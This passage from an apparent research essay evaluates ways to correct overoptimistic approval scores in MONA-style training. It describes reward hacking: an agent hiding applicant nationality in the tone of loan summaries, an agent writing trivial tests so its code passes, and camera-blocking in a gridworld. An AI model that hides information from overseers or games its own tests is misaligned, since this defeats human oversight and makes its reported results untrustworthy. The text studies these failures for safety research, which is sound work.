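The choice of class is critical because the agent's behavior depends on how the actions rank. Suppose the developer has records of equal numbers of plans like A and plans like B from the earlier example. Plans like A delivered about 84% of the value that raters expected, and plans like B about 51%. If the developer puts them all in one class and multiplies every score by the average of about 67%, A's score becomes 4.5 and B's becomes 5.7, so B still ranks higher. With separate classes for short and long plans, A's score becomes 5.7 and B's becomes 4.3, so A ranks higher.

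Kahneman and Tversky's regression formula has the same limitation, because moving all the scores in a class toward the same average doesn't change their order. A single correction can still restore the balance between approval and immediate reward.

Park and colleagues tested a more detailed correction on their process reward model. They used recorded outcomes from 500 math questions and accounted for context such as the question type and the step's position. Simpler methods that shifted or rescaled all the scores worked for some weak models but typically failed on the competition problems. With the detailed correction, the average squared error on those problems fell from 0.41 to 0.07 in the worst case. However, none of the models solved more than about 14% of the competition problems on a single attempt, so a low forecast for every solution would also have done fairly well.

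The correction also helped Park and colleagues decide how many of 64 possible attempts a model should make at each problem. The original scores were so optimistic that the weakest model made only about one attempt per problem, and it solved 23% of the standard problems. With corrected scores, it made about 41 attempts on average and solved 46%, close to the 48% it solved with all 64.

Asking raters to look for problems is a simpler remedy, but it may only lower the scores without helping raters tell good work from bad. When Kaddour and colleagues told models to search for bugs before judging finished code, the average overestimate fell by 13 to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the scores of good and bad solutions fell by almost the same amount. For the other two models, the scores of bad solutions fell further than those of good ones, which would improve the ranking, but the differences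 could be due to chance.

No one has tried these corrections on human raters. To do so, a developer would need records of ratings by people who had similar knowledge of the task and had seen similar explanations from the agent.

### A fixed record or one that changes during training

Using outcomes to correct approval could undo the protection MONA is supposed to provide. Farquhar and colleagues showed how this can happen in an experiment on loan applications. The agent had to summarize an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the decision that earned the reward, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

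When a language model scored the summaries for mentions of nationality, the MONA agent learned to make decisions without using nationality. The researchers then based approval on a simulated outcome instead, giving each summary to a separate, fixed model and rewarding the agent according to that model's decision. The agent learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, and the fixed model's decisions followed the tone. Reward hacking returned even though the agent still learned from only one step at a time.

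Hindsight feedback worked in the shopping experiment, which also used simulated outcomes, because the chatbot couldn't change a television's resolution by describing it differently. The loan agent's summary, however, directly affected the simulated decision. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can help against hacks within a single step, but they think it is safer to keep foresight and deal with those hacks in other ways.

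A fixed record of past outcomes avoids the problem in the loan experiment. If the developer completes the record before training starts, the agent can't change it, and approval for a step doesn't depend on that particular step's outcome. The record can still reward bad behavior if earlier agents were hacking and nobody noticed. The agent might also learn to make a long plan look short so that the rater puts it in a more favorable class.

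A record that the developer keeps updating with the agent's own results is riskier. Suppose that in the programming experiment, the agent's code passes 60% of its tests when they are thorough and 95% when they are trivial. An updated record would show that trivial tests lead to better results, so the correction would increase the approval for writing them. The agent would then write more trivial tests, which would add more good results to the record. The agent wouldn't have to plan this, because training would reinforce writing trivial tests.

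More accurate forecasts don't solve this problem if they predict the wrong thing. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market that sets the approval in the loan experiment. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, so the agent would get approval for the hack. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, notes that developers often train and test such agents with tools that share assumptions about what counts as progress. If the record uses the same assumptions as the raters, it can't reveal their shared errors.

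*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a small study of the gridworld, comes closest to testing a fixed record. Heath trained two simple models on samples of past behavior, one to predict whether a run would end as intended and the other to predict whether it would end in reward hacking. The approval reward was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

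The lack of hacking is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely completes anything has little opportunity to hack. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so longer training might have produced either better behavior or more hacking. Heath's models also learned from examples that identified the hacks, and a developer wouldn't have such examples for hacks that nobody can detect. Raters' errors could also be correlated, for example if they share an optimistic bias, but Heath leaves this to future work.

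A reasonable compromise would be to keep the record fixed during each training run and update it only between runs. Before adding new outcomes, people could check them with a measure that the agent wasn't trained on, such as the hidden tests in the programming experiment. The correction would probably still be too small by the end of a run, because training would have led the agent toward steps that raters overrate more than they overrated the steps in the record. To measure the shortfall, the developer could compare ratings with outcomes for a random sample of the trained agent's steps, without using those outcomes as rewards.
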